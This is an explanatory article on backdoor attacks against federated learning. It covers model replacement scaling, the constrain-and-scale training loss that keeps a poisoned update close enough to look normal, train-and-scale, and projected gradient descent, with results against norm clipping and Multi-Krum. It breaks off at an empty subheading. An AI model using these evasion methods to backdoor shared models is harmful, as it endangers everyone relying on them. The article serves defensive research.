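# The constrain-and-scale model poisoning attack and how it fares against Multi-Krum and norm clipping

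## Federated learning, backdoors and the two defences

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that many participants keep to themselves. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own phone or servers and sends only the change in the model's weights to a central server, which averages the changes. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2019 Google trained parts of its Gboard keyboard this way and Apple its recogniser for "Hey Siri". Keeping the raw data with the clients is good for privacy, but the server cannot check the origin of the changes it averages.

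*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit et al., 2018) showed that a single malicious client could plant hidden behaviour in the model that everyone receives. In its method, constrain-and-scale, the client trains a model that looks normal to the server, then enlarges the update so that it survives averaging. The question is whether one client can still do this when the server screens the updates it receives or limits their size.

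### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, the algorithm on which most later work builds. In each round of training, the server sends the current global model, G, to a new random subset of clients. Each client trains G on its own data for a few passes to produce a local model, then returns its update, the difference between the local model and G. The server combines the updates and adds the result to G.

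Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the server's step as

G_new = G + (η/N) × (sum of the m updates)

where N is the number of clients in all, m is the number taking part in the round, and η (eta) is a learning rate that the server sets. When η = N/m, the factor in front of the sum becomes 1/m and the new global model is the plain average of the m clients' models. A smaller η moves G only part of the way there. In their image-classification experiment N is 100, m is 10 and η is 1, so each round carries G a tenth of the way to the average. Their word-prediction experiment has 83,293 clients, 100 of them per round, and η = 800, which comes very close to a plain average. In both cases one client's update enters the global model at roughly a hundredth of its size, and the scaling half of the attack exists to undo that dilution.

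Averaging the clients' weights works because every client starts the round from the same G. Without a shared starting point, averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks ordinarily gives a poor model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own small sample. The average of a pair did better than either network alone when both started from the same random weights, but did badly when they started from different ones.

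Their original algorithm also gives clients with more data more weight. Many attack papers instead count every client equally. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, does the same, because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by overstating how much data it holds. This difference in weighting is one of several reasons why results are hard to compare across papers.

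An attacker with one client may also be insignificant in a large deployment but very powerful in a small one. Avent and colleagues put a typical phone deployment at a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round, so a given phone will probably take part once or never. When hospitals or banks train a model together, there may be 2 to 100 clients, and most of them take part in every round. The 100-client image experiment, with a tenth of the clients in each round, resembles the hospital setting more than the phone setting.

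### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an output the attacker chose on inputs the attacker chose, while its other outputs stay normal. For images, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the attacker's model to classify cars with racing stripes as birds while still classifying other cars correctly. CIFAR-10 has only 21 pictures of striped cars, so they used 18 for training and kept 3 for testing. For text, they used a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. The backdoored model suggests "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

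Bagdasaryan and colleagues call a backdoor semantic when its trigger is a feature of the scene or phrase itself, so nobody has to alter the photograph or sentence while the model is in use. An older kind of backdoor relies on a small pattern of pixels, which the attacker must add to each image to have it misread. The difference matters when a model runs on many devices. In their example, a car's road-sign reader mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign, and every car running the model makes this mistake wherever the advertisement hangs.

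In these experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues arranged the data so that no honest client held any picture with the backdoor feature, which favoured the attacker. They note that the attack also works when honest clients do hold such pictures, but that the model then forgets the backdoor sooner. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, so ordinary training could partly undo the attack.

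A cruder attacker might only want to ruin the model. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that if the server uses any fixed weighted average, a single machine that sends arbitrary values and knows what the others send can make the result equal any vector. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way.) The paper was concerned with failures that stop training from converging, which an operator would notice because accuracy collapses. A backdoor attacker needs the model to stay accurate so that the operator doesn't notice the attack. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), another early study of such attacks, requires the attacker's strategy to maintain good performance on the test set.

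Ordinary monitoring therefore misses a backdoor. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested several attacks on models that predict engine faults and found that the backdoored models performed almost normally on clean data. It concluded that operators must also test on inputs that carry the trigger. A researcher who planted the trigger can do this, but a server operator usually does not know what the trigger is, so the defence has to work on the updates themselves.

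Poisoning only the training data is a weaker attack than poisoning the model. A data poisoner adds mislabelled examples to a client's dataset and lets the normal software do the training, while a model poisoner runs the training and can change the weights before sending them. Avent and colleagues note that poisoned data also produce an altered update, so data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning. They conjectured that the general attack is strictly stronger but knew of no proof. The measurements of Bagdasaryan and colleagues fit the conjecture. On CIFAR-10, a model poisoner with 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. On word prediction, model poisoning reached 50% mean success over 100 rounds with 0.01% of the clients, about eight people, while data poisoning needed 2.5%. That would be about 2,000 people, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as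 400.

### What the attacker controls and knows

The attacker in this literature fully controls one or a few clients, such as phones on which malware controls the learning software. It chooses their training data and how they train, and it can change the resulting weights before submission and adjust its approach from round to round. It does not control the server, the aggregation rule or the honest clients, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume train correctly on their own data. It is reasonable to assume that some clients are malicious, because a system open to millions of phones cannot reliably keep out every compromised one, and the frameworks Bagdasaryan and colleagues examined did not check that a client had trained as instructed.

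Papers differ more in what they assume the attacker knows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a defence should hold even against someone who knows how it works, and let the attacker know the server's detection algorithm. Sun and colleagues give the attacker the exact limit on update size. Blanchard and colleagues go further and let malicious machines see every honest contribution before choosing their own. In BackFed, by contrast, the attacker does not know which rule the server uses. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) takes a middle position, in which the attacker may adapt to the general design of the defence but sees neither its running thresholds nor the current honest updates.

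Constrain-and-scale assumes that the attacker knows what test the server applies, because the attack's training penalty must approximate that test. A defence tested only against attackers without this knowledge has therefore not been tested against constrain-and-scale. For either defence to work, the server must be able to inspect or bound each update separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, makes this difficult.

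### Why honest updates differ

Honest clients send different updates because their data differ, which makes malicious updates harder to screen out. A phone, for example, holds one person's photographs and writing, which are not a fair sample of the whole population's. Such data are called non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution. Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, roughly 100 digits each, so the differences come from real handwriting. Many other experiments create the differences artificially by dividing the classes unevenly among clients. Dao and colleagues found that published studies set the degree of unevenness quite differently, so "non-IID" data in one paper can be much less uneven than in another.

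A client that trains on a small, lopsided dataset overfits to it, so its local model drifts away from the global model G and may do badly on other clients' data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tracked this on CIFAR-10 over 100 rounds with no attack, starting from a global model with 91% accuracy. Of the 100 participants, 28 sent at least one model with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The updates also pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Averaging still works because the idiosyncratic parts of the updates largely cancel once the global model is close to convergence.

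The typical distance of an honest update from the average honest update, here called the benign spread and written s, determines how far a malicious update can lie from that average without standing out. A server that rejects every unusual update also rejects honest people with unusual data, who are much of the reason for using federated learning. If it accepts their updates, it also has to accept malicious ones that lie no further from the average. Blanchard and colleagues avoided this dilemma by assuming that honest contributions are independent draws from a single distribution, which phone data are not. Subramanian and colleagues still list limited selectivity on non-IID data among the weaknesses of such rules.

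### How researchers measure success

The attack success rate, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call backdoor accuracy, is the share of backdoor inputs on which the global model gives the attacker's output. Main-task accuracy is the global model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged main-task accuracy. Main-task accuracy can be low even without an attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word model reached only about 20%, because next-word prediction is hard.

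A success rate also depends on which inputs the researchers count. Bagdasaryan and colleagues scored each image backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photographs, so a rate near 100% shows that the model learned the backdoor but is weaker evidence that it would work on new striped cars. In their test of a pixel-pattern backdoor, an attack that failed completely still scored 10%, because a tenth of the pictures really were birds.

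Attacks also differ in timing. In a single-round attack, also called single-shot, the attacker acts once, and researchers measure how long the backdoor lasts as honest training continues. In a repeated attack, malicious clients take part whenever the server selects them. Sun and colleagues compared random selection, where the number of attackers varies from round to round, with a version in which exactly one attacker appears at fixed intervals. Fixed intervals were slightly better for the attacker. With 30 clients per round, compromising 3.3% of all clients corresponds to one attacker in every round, and 0.33% to one in every tenth round. The meaning of "single-shot" varies between papers. In BackFed, all the malicious clients, 10% of the total, attack in the same round, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues used one malicious client.

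Papers also differ in how they summarise a backdoor's success rate over many rounds. Dao and colleagues average the rate over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack. They separately report its peak and the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds the rate stays above 50% after the attack stops. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a looser standard and count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round, because they consider a security hole dangerous even if someone later closes it. That standard is fair for a model that goes out to users continuously, but a backdoor that fades before release harms nobody if the operator releases only the finished model.

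### Norm clipping and Multi-Krum

Norm clipping limits how far any one client can move the model. Before averaging, the server shrinks any update longer than a fixed bound M to length M. Sun and colleagues tested this defence against a backdoor attacker who knows M.

Multi-Krum extends Krum, a selection rule by Blanchard and colleagues. It scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours and averages only the few with the best scores. Flower, a software framework for federated learning, includes an implementation. Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* shows that the operator must state in advance how many malicious clients to expect.

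## Why the attacker scales up its update

Averaging shrinks each client's contribution to the global model, so a malicious client achieves very little by submitting its backdoored model unscaled. It therefore multiplies its update by enough to undo the averaging before submitting it.

### A toy example

Suppose the server selects 10 clients and takes the plain average of their updates. Nine clients are honest, and each sends an update about 2 units long. An update's length is the square root of the summed squares of all its weight changes. The nine honest updates cancel out. The tenth client is the attacker, which has trained a backdoored model X at distance 1.5 from the global model G. A length of 2 is realistic for at least one task, since 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds of Sun and colleagues' handwriting experiments.

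The attacker's unscaled update has length 1.5. Averaging divides it by 10, so the global model moves 0.15 towards X. If the attacker first multiplies the update by 10, the submission has length 15. Averaging reduces this to 1.5, and the new global model is X.

Repeating the unscaled attack works only slowly. If the attacker took part in every round and the honest updates kept cancelling out, each round would close a tenth of the remaining gap, and the model would need seven rounds to get halfway. A real attacker takes part less often, and honest training works against the attack in the rounds between. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this the naive approach and use it as their baseline. They found that the attacker must be selected often, that the attack is very slow even then, and that it gets much weaker as the number of clients per round grows.

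### Deriving the scaled submission

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the scaled version model replacement. The attacker wants the server's averaging rule to produce X as the new global model. Write U for the attacker's own update and H for the sum of the m − 1 honest ones:

X = G + (η/N) × (U + H)

Solving for U gives

U = (N/η) × (X − G) − H

This submission would replace the model exactly, but the attacker cannot compute it without seeing the honest updates. Near convergence the honest updates mostly cancel, so H is small and the attacker can drop it:

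U ≈ γ(X − G), where γ = N/η

Adding G turns this update into the model that the attacker submits, γ(X − G) + G.

With plain averaging, η = N/m, so γ equals the number of clients in the round, which is 10 in the toy example. The CIFAR-10 experiment also has 10 clients per round, but its γ is 100 because the attacker must make up for the server's smaller η. If the server weights clients by how much data they hold, the scaling factor depends on the attacker's share of the round's data. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, a client with 5% of that data needs a factor of 20 if the server adopts the weighted average in full.

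*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* describes the same multiplication under the name explicit boosting, and presents it as independent work. Its main experiment matches the toy example, with 10 clients, one attacker and a factor of 10. The attacker wanted a clothing classifier to label one particular sandal as a sneaker. After three rounds the global model made this error with high confidence, and it still converged to good accuracy on other images. Training first and multiplying afterwards worked much better than including the factor in the training objective so that the optimiser accounted for the later division.

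### When the assumptions fail

Putting the attacker's approximate submission back into the server's rule gives

G_new = X + (η/N) × H

The new model therefore misses X by the distance that the honest clients would have moved G by themselves. In the toy example, that distance is zero. If the nine honest updates were perpendicular to one another, their sum would have length 6 and the model would land 0.6 from X, in a direction that probably has little to do with the backdoor. If all nine pointed the same way, the model would land 1.8 from X, which is more than the distance from G to X.

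Honest updates are similar early in training, when the model is learning common words or shapes from every client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues injected one word-prediction backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors injected in the very early rounds tended to disappear quickly, while those injected after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. An attacker cannot choose when the server selects it, but this gives the server only limited protection, because deployed systems often keep training after the model has converged.

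The attacker also needs a rough estimate of N and η. In the toy example, guessing a factor of 5 would move the model only halfway from G to X, and guessing 20 would move it twice as far as intended. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not consider this a serious obstacle. They note that an attacker with several chances can approach the right factor by trial, and in their word-prediction experiment a factor well above N/η did not break the model's accuracy.

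Scaling did more harm in other networks. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied a distributed version of the attack, in which several malicious clients each plant one part of the trigger. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, main-task accuracy fell to 2.75% in the attack round with a factor of 110, only 10% above the 100 needed for exact replacement in their set-up. Xie and colleagues blame the scaling itself, which they think disturbs more weights in a complex network. Another possible cause is that X, the model the attacker trained, was poor. They divided this dataset so unevenly that a typical client probably held only a few of the 200 classes, and model replacement installs X with any weaknesses it has on the main task.

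The derivation assumes one attacker per round, or several that divide one update between them. Two attackers that each sent the full submission in the toy example would together move the model 3 units instead of 1.5. Xie and colleagues saw this kind of failure when all their attackers sent scaled updates in the same round. The global model failed at its main task, and the attack performed poorly.

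Scaling matters most to an attacker with very few clients, which may explain why it helped little in *Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021). They multiplied malicious updates by 5 and by 10 and found that success rose only slightly while accuracy fell. In their standard set-up, half the clients in each round were malicious. If those clients' updates agree, the same arithmetic shows that a factor of 2 already replaces the global model with X, and a factor of 10 moves it five times as far as X.

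### What the 2018 experiments found

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tested model replacement against a server with no defence. They used γ = 100 on both the 100-client image task and the far larger Reddit word-prediction task. In the single-round experiments, the model trained normally for five rounds, one attacker then submitted a single malicious update, and honest training continued for 95 more rounds.

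On both tasks, the attack success rate rose to almost 100% immediately after the attacker's submission, without hurting main-task accuracy. An attacker that poisoned its training data but did not scale its update failed to introduce the backdoor in a single round. One scaled submission could also carry several backdoors. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained X on ten trigger sentences at once, the next global model scored at least 90% on each, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

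Dilution also explains the gap between the two kinds of poisoning in the repeated attack on CIFAR-10, where a model poisoner with 1% of the clients matched a data poisoner with 20%. About two of the data poisoner's clients take part in each round. The server divides each of their updates by 100, so together they move the model only about 2% of the way towards a backdoored one and must build up the backdoor over many rounds. The model poisoner's single client takes part in only about one round in ten, but it replaces the whole model each time.

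Later studies confirm that the attack works on an undefended server. Xie and colleagues reached high success rates with single-shot attacks on three image datasets and a set of loan records. Dao and colleagues measured rates of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwritten characters, but their attacker was much stronger than the one in 2018. On CIFAR-10 it controlled ten clients, as many as the server normally selects for a round.

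### How long the backdoor lasts

Once the attacker stops, honest training tends to gradually erase the backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) explains this with a simplified case in which the backdoor depends on a single weight that the attacker has raised. Any later round in which honest clients lower that weight may erase the backdoor, so the backdoor becomes less likely to survive with every round. A backdoor should therefore last longer when it depends on weights that honest clients seldom change.

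Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction results fit this account. About 94% of the word-prediction model's weights are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. Backdoors with unusual trigger sentences lasted longest. A backdoor that completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep" faded sooner, but still worked for more than 20 rounds. Among the image backdoors, cars in front of striped walls outlasted green cars, perhaps because green cars look more like the honest clients' pictures.

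The success rate of the image backdoors unexpectedly dropped soon after the attack and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker's low learning rate. Training at that rate produces a backdoored model close to G, but the models around it lack the backdoor. Honest clients train at a higher rate and soon push the global model out of the small backdoored region. Because the attack has already shifted the model toward the backdoor, later training often leads it back to a backdoored version.

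Estimates of how long a backdoor lasts vary enormously, even on the same kind of task. Zhang and colleagues trained a Reddit word predictor and found that an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% success after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. Dao and colleagues, also with a Reddit word predictor, found that model replacement stayed above 95% for the 200 rounds they tracked after the attack. Several differences could explain this:

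- Dao and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the clients for 200 rounds. Zhang and colleagues allowed one malicious client per attacked round, for as few as 40 rounds.
- The server of Zhang and colleagues clipped long updates, which rules out full replacement.
- Dao and colleagues used the rare trigger "pasta from Astoria tastes". The triggers of Zhang and colleagues were phrases such as "people in Athens are", whose words turn up constantly in honest clients' posts.

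How long the backdoor lasts also depends on the task. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) repeated the distributed attack of Xie and colleagues in its single-shot form. The success rate 120 rounds later was 70.72% on CIFAR-10 and 0.95% on a set of German traffic signs. Xie and colleagues also compared their distributed attack with an ordinary one, in which one attacker plants the whole trigger. On handwritten digits, the ordinary attack's success rate had fallen to 21% after 50 rounds, and the distributed attack's to 89%.

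Part of this durability comes from the server's learning rate. Dao and colleagues found that a high rate helps a repeated attack take hold faster but also lets honest training remove the backdoor faster. A low rate of 0.1 makes the backdoor more durable. Both Xie and colleagues and *Beyond Traditional Threats* used 0.1 in their single-shot tests, and the 2018 CIFAR-10 experiment used an equivalent setting. A low rate forces the attacker to use a larger scaling factor, but honest training then takes longer to undo a successful replacement.

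Sun and colleagues found that, on an undefended server, the attack weakened once malicious clients made up less than 1% of the total. Their honest clients held correctly labelled examples, so they could partly repair the model between attacks. The 2018 image experiments did not allow this, so those lifespans are probably overestimates.

Newer attacks, which plant the backdoor by other means, can last much longer on servers without defences. *SPA* (2025) trains the model to represent trigger images much as it represents ordinary images of the target class. With three malicious clients, its backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack ended. *STAIN-FL* (2026) found that high success rates decay quickly but that a weaker backdoor can linger. The success rate in its most persistent case, which used plain averaging, had not settled below 20% after 919 rounds.

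### Scaling by less than the full factor

An attacker doesn't have to replace the model completely. In the word-prediction task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 100% success with a factor of 100, but smaller factors also had high success. Xie and colleagues found that success on CIFAR-10 passed 90% and then barely changed once the factor exceeded 40. Full replacement there needs a factor of 100, so by the formula, a factor of 40 takes the model only 40% of the way to X.

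A partial move can be enough because the model outputs the attacker's label as soon as that label scores higher than the others, which can happen well before the weights reach X. However, the effect of a partial move is less durable. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, larger scaling factors raised the success rate measured 90 rounds later, even when they did not raise it immediately after the attack.

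Smaller factors appeal to an attacker because they make the submission shorter. In the toy example, a factor of 4 would reduce the submission's length from 15 to 6, and the model would move 0.6 towards X.

### The submission is far longer than an honest update

In the toy example, even an update of length 6 is three times as long as an honest one, and the full submission is more than seven times as long. Nearly all of that length comes from the scaling, because X is closer to G than the honest models are.

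Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this on real backdoors. They trained word-prediction backdoors with no penalty for looking abnormal and scaled the updates by 80. The scaled update for "pasta from Astoria tastes delicious" had length 26.7, and the one for the same sentence ending in "is palatable" had length 89.5. Before scaling, the backdoored models were therefore only about 0.3 and 1.1 away from G. Rare target words, common trigger words, and planting several backdoors at once all required longer updates.

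A server that can see individual updates can easily notice the scaling. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) concludes that rules based on update length can easily filter out boosted updates, and *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) treats a limit on length as a necessary defence against model replacement. The server may also test each submitted model on ordinary data. The scaled model is γ times as far from G as X is, so it may perform badly. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* found that accuracy checks and statistics of the weight changes could each expose its simple boosted attack.

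Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that secure aggregation hides individual updates and that honest updates vary widely. That variation protects an attacker only if its submission falls within the honest range, and a submission of length 15 among updates of length 2 falls outside it. To bring the submission within range, the attacker must use a smaller scaling factor, split the update among several clients, or find an X closer to G. Finding a closer X is one use of the training penalty in constrain-and-scale.

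## How the training loss is constrained

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. In constrain-and-scale, the attacker adds a second term to this loss, which grows as the backdoored model X becomes more unusual by the server's standard. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the combined loss as

L = α × L_class + (1 − α) × L_ano

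L_class is the usual classification loss, which measures wrong answers, and L_ano is the anomaly loss, which penalizes the model for looking abnormal. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

### What each term does

L_class covers both the main task and the backdoor, because the attacker's training batches contain examples of each. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 20 of the 64 images in each batch were backdoor examples, and the rest were ordinary images with correct labels. The ordinary images teach the model not to apply the backdoor label to images without the backdoor. A backdoor that can appear on any picture needs more of them. The pixel-pattern backdoor needed 20,000 ordinary images instead of the usual 640, because with fewer the model classified most pictures as birds.

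For word prediction, Bagdasaryan and colleagues also changed L_class. Ordinary training computes the loss on the model's prediction of every word in a 64-word sequence. The attacker replaces the end of the sequence with the trigger sentence and computes the loss only on the last word. The model learns little besides the new completion, so X stays close to G even without a penalty.

The attacker designs L_ano to mimic the server's test. If the server measures how far each submitted model lies from G, L_ano can be the distance from X to G. The formula doesn't fix a particular L_ano, so constrain-and-scale is a family of attacks, one for each test that the attacker can write as a loss. Training can only reduce a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, so when a server's rule just accepts or rejects updates, the attacker needs a smooth substitute for it.

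With α = 1 the penalty disappears and the attacker trains an ordinary backdoored model. With α = 0 only the penalty remains, and if it measures distance from G, X never leaves G. The toy example shows what happens in between. There, training without a penalty put X at a distance of 1.5 from G. Suppose that L_class is the squared distance to that point, L_ano is the squared distance to G, and X moves along the line between them. At distance d from G the combined loss is

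α(d − 1.5)² + (1 − α)d²

which is smallest at d = 1.5α. An α of 0.8 puts X at 1.2, and an α of 0.2 puts it at 0.3. The second model looks far more normal, but it has gone only a fifth of the way to the weights that serve the backdoor best.

The same α can have very different effects in two papers, because its influence depends on the scales of the two losses. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) points out that a single weight works well for one penalty but badly for several of different sizes. In its example, the classification loss is 10 and the two penalties are 1 and 0.0001. The smaller penalty has almost no effect on training, so the model may still fail the test that this penalty represents. For an attacker facing several tests, the paper proposes rescaling all the losses to the size of the largest before applying α.

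*Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2025) treats adjusting α as the adaptive part of the attack. It describes a later method, AutoAdapt, that starts with a small α and gradually increases the attack's effectiveness.

### The algorithm, step by step

Like an honest client, the attacker starts with a copy, X, of the global model G. It then trains X over several passes through its data. Before each pass, it measures the classification loss on the backdoor examples alone and stops training if this is below a set threshold. Otherwise, in each batch, it replaces some ordinary examples with backdoor examples, then changes X's weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the combined loss. At scheduled points it lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of these changes. When training ends, it submits γ(X − G) + G, where γ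 scales the difference between X and G to offset the server's averaging.

The attacker trains for longer than an honest client but at a lower learning rate. On CIFAR-10, honest clients made two passes over their data at a constant rate. The attacker made six, starting at half that rate and dividing its rate by ten every two passes. On word prediction, the attacker made ten passes at a tenth of the honest clients' rate.

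Small steps keep X close to G, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that they also make the backdoor last longer. The researchers also tried elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy for forgetting in neural networks, but it did not improve their results. This method penalises changes to the weights that matter most for an earlier task.

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" isn't entirely consistent about the effect of the attacker's learning rate. For the main CIFAR-10 experiments, it attributes the temporary drop in attack success after the injection to the low rate, and says that a higher rate prevents the drop but may produce an anomalous model. In an appendix, it reports that the drop and recovery disappeared with a much lower starting rate of 0.0001. The appendix attack also limited the norm of its submission, so the learning rate may not be the only cause of the difference.

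The early stop keeps X from drifting further than the backdoor requires. However, it depends only on the backdoor loss, and the algorithm never checks whether the finished submission would pass the server's test. Training can therefore end with a model that has learned the backdoor but still looks abnormal, even before it is scaled.

### The penalty acts before the scaling

During training the penalty measures X, but the server receives γ(X − G) + G. A model that passes the test before scaling may therefore fail it afterwards. How much the scaling matters depends on the test:

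- **Length of the update.** Scaling multiplies it by γ.
- **Direction of the update.** Scaling has no effect, since γ(X − G) points the same way as X − G.
- **Accuracy of the submitted model.** Scaling may reduce it.

If the server accepts updates up to length S, the submission passes only when

‖X − G‖ ≤ S / γ

where ‖X − G‖ is the distance between X and G. In the toy example, with γ = 10 and a limit of 2, X must lie within 0.2 of G. That requires an α of about 0.13, which puts X only 13% of the way to the weights that training would reach without the penalty.

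X must therefore contain the backdoor and stay accurate on the main task while remaining within a region whose radius is γ times smaller than the server's limit. This is possible for some backdoors because they require little change to the model, but a strong enough penalty prevents the model from learning others at all.

An attacker could avoid the mismatch by applying the penalty to the scaled submission during training. The published algorithm does not do this, so the attacker has to find values of α and γ that work together.

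### Train-and-scale

Bagdasaryan and colleagues offer a simpler method, train-and-scale, for servers that test only the size of updates. The attacker trains X until it converges, with no anomaly penalty, and then chooses the scaling factor to fit the server's limit:

γ = S / ‖X − G‖

The submission then has length exactly S. In the toy example, a limit of 2 gives γ = 1.33. After the server averages ten updates, the global model moves 0.2 towards X, which is 13% of the way.

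Under the same allowance, an attacker using constrain-and-scale can apply the full factor of 10 if the penalty keeps X within 0.2 of G. The submission again has length 2 and moves the global model by 0.2, but this time the model reaches X. Both methods move the model equally far, so the outcome depends on which one finds the direction in which a movement of 0.2 strengthens the backdoor most.

According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, train-and-scale works better against such simple tests. They argue that unconstrained training increases the weights with the most effect on the backdoor, so the scaling afterwards matters less. The toy example makes this plausible, because a distance penalty mainly shortens the update and the scaling then lengthens it again. The penalty helps only if it also leads training to a better direction. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues report no direct comparison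 of the two methods on a test that checks only the update's length.

Keeping S secret gives the server limited protection. The server must avoid rejecting most honest updates, so S has to lie near the top of their range of lengths, which an attacker can estimate by training ordinary models. In the word-prediction task, only 5% of honest updates were longer than one such estimate.

### The cosine-similarity experiment

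Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that constrain-and-scale does better against subtler tests. Their evidence comes from tests based on cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of two vectors align. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Comparing the directions of the clients' updates does not expose a single attacker, because honest updates are almost perpendicular to each other. A malicious update that is also perpendicular to them looks like an update from one more unrelated client, whatever its scaling factor. Some defences reject updates that are too similar to each other, which could catch an attacker that splits one update among several clients, but the attacker can evade this by splitting the update into perpendicular parts.

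A test that compares each submitted model with G is harder to evade. Suppose that G has length 20 in the toy example and that all updates are perpendicular to it. An honest model, 2 units from G, has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with G. The backdoored model X, at 1.5 units, scores 0.997 and looks more normal than the honest one. After tenfold scaling the submission is 15 units from G and its similarity drops to 0.8. (The paper's text has the scaling increase the similarity, but both this geometry and the penalty it uses imply a decrease.)

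For this test the anomaly loss is

L_ano = 1 − cos(X, G)

which is zero when X and G point in exactly the same direction. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried different values of α and γ on the backdoor "pasta from Astoria is delicious". An attacker can make the submission more similar to G by reducing γ or by training more slowly, but a smaller γ also weakens the backdoor. Constrain-and-scale gave a better trade-off. It reached a higher attack success rate than train-and-scale while keeping the submission's similarity to G high.

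This result supports using a penalty against a test that the attacker knows, but it is narrow because the comparison covers a single trigger phrase and the penalty measures the same quantity as the server's test. A model trained to pass this test could easily fail another. For example, doubling every weight in G moves the model a long way but leaves the cosine similarity at 1, so a server that also measured length would detect the change.

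### Similar attacks with different constraints

Later papers test several attacks related to constrain-and-scale, and the names they use do not always show what the attacker did. The simplest is plain scaling, which multiplies the update without adding a penalty to the training loss. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu et al., 2023) credits this "scaling attack" to the 2018 paper and uses a factor of 5. With the ten clients per round used there, full replacement under a plain average would need a factor of 10.

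*FedGrad* (2023), which proposes a defence, uses the name constrain-and-scale. Its table of attack settings gives a scaling factor of 100 for this attack and 1 for an "unconstrained attack". The table lists no α or anomaly loss, so it does not show how the attacker constrained its training.

#### A hard limit in place of a penalty

Projected gradient descent replaces the penalty with a strict limit on the distance between X and G. The attacker trains X as usual, but whenever X ends up outside a ball around G, the attacker moves it straight back to the surface and continues training from there. In the toy example, with a radius of 0.2, a model that has drifted 0.5 from G returns to a distance of 0.2 in the same direction from G. Repeated projection lets the attacker keep looking for a better direction inside the ball, whereas train-and-scale fits the length only once, after training.

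Sun and colleagues choose the radius to allow for the later scaling. If the server's limit is M and the attacker will multiply the update by γ, the ball has radius M/γ, so the scaled update can never exceed M. With 30 clients per round and a server learning rate of 1, limits of 3, 5 and 10 became radii of 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33. This fixes the mismatch in the original algorithm, whose penalty does not account for γ. They add that this method may still not be the best single-round attack, because an attacker could directly construct the most harmful update within the limit, without scaling.

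*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested projected gradient descent with and without model replacement. Without replacement, the attacker submits X unscaled and relies on repeated participation to build up the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with norm clipping, the server's limit and the radius of the attacker's ball were both 2. With replacement, the attacker reduced the radius to 0.1 before scaling. For a client with a tenth of the round's data, scaling would turn an update of length 0.1 into one of length 1, which is within the server's limit.

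A ball that satisfies a length limit may still be too large for other defences. With a radius of 2, the attack did not get past Krum or Multi-Krum, so Wang and colleagues made the ball smaller to hide the malicious model among the honest ones. Unlike the 2018 backdoors, theirs use "edge-case" inputs, which are rare in the ordinary data, such as photographs of one airline's planes labelled as trucks. When their attack does better than an earlier one, the rare inputs may be as much the reason as the projection.

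If the loss is convex, so that every local minimum is also a global one, then for each strength of distance penalty there is a hard limit on distance that gives the same best model X. This equivalence isn't guaranteed for neural networks. A hard limit is easier to choose in practice because the attacker can set it directly from the server's limit, whereas α, which controls the penalty's strength, isn't a distance.

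#### Close to the global model or close to honest models

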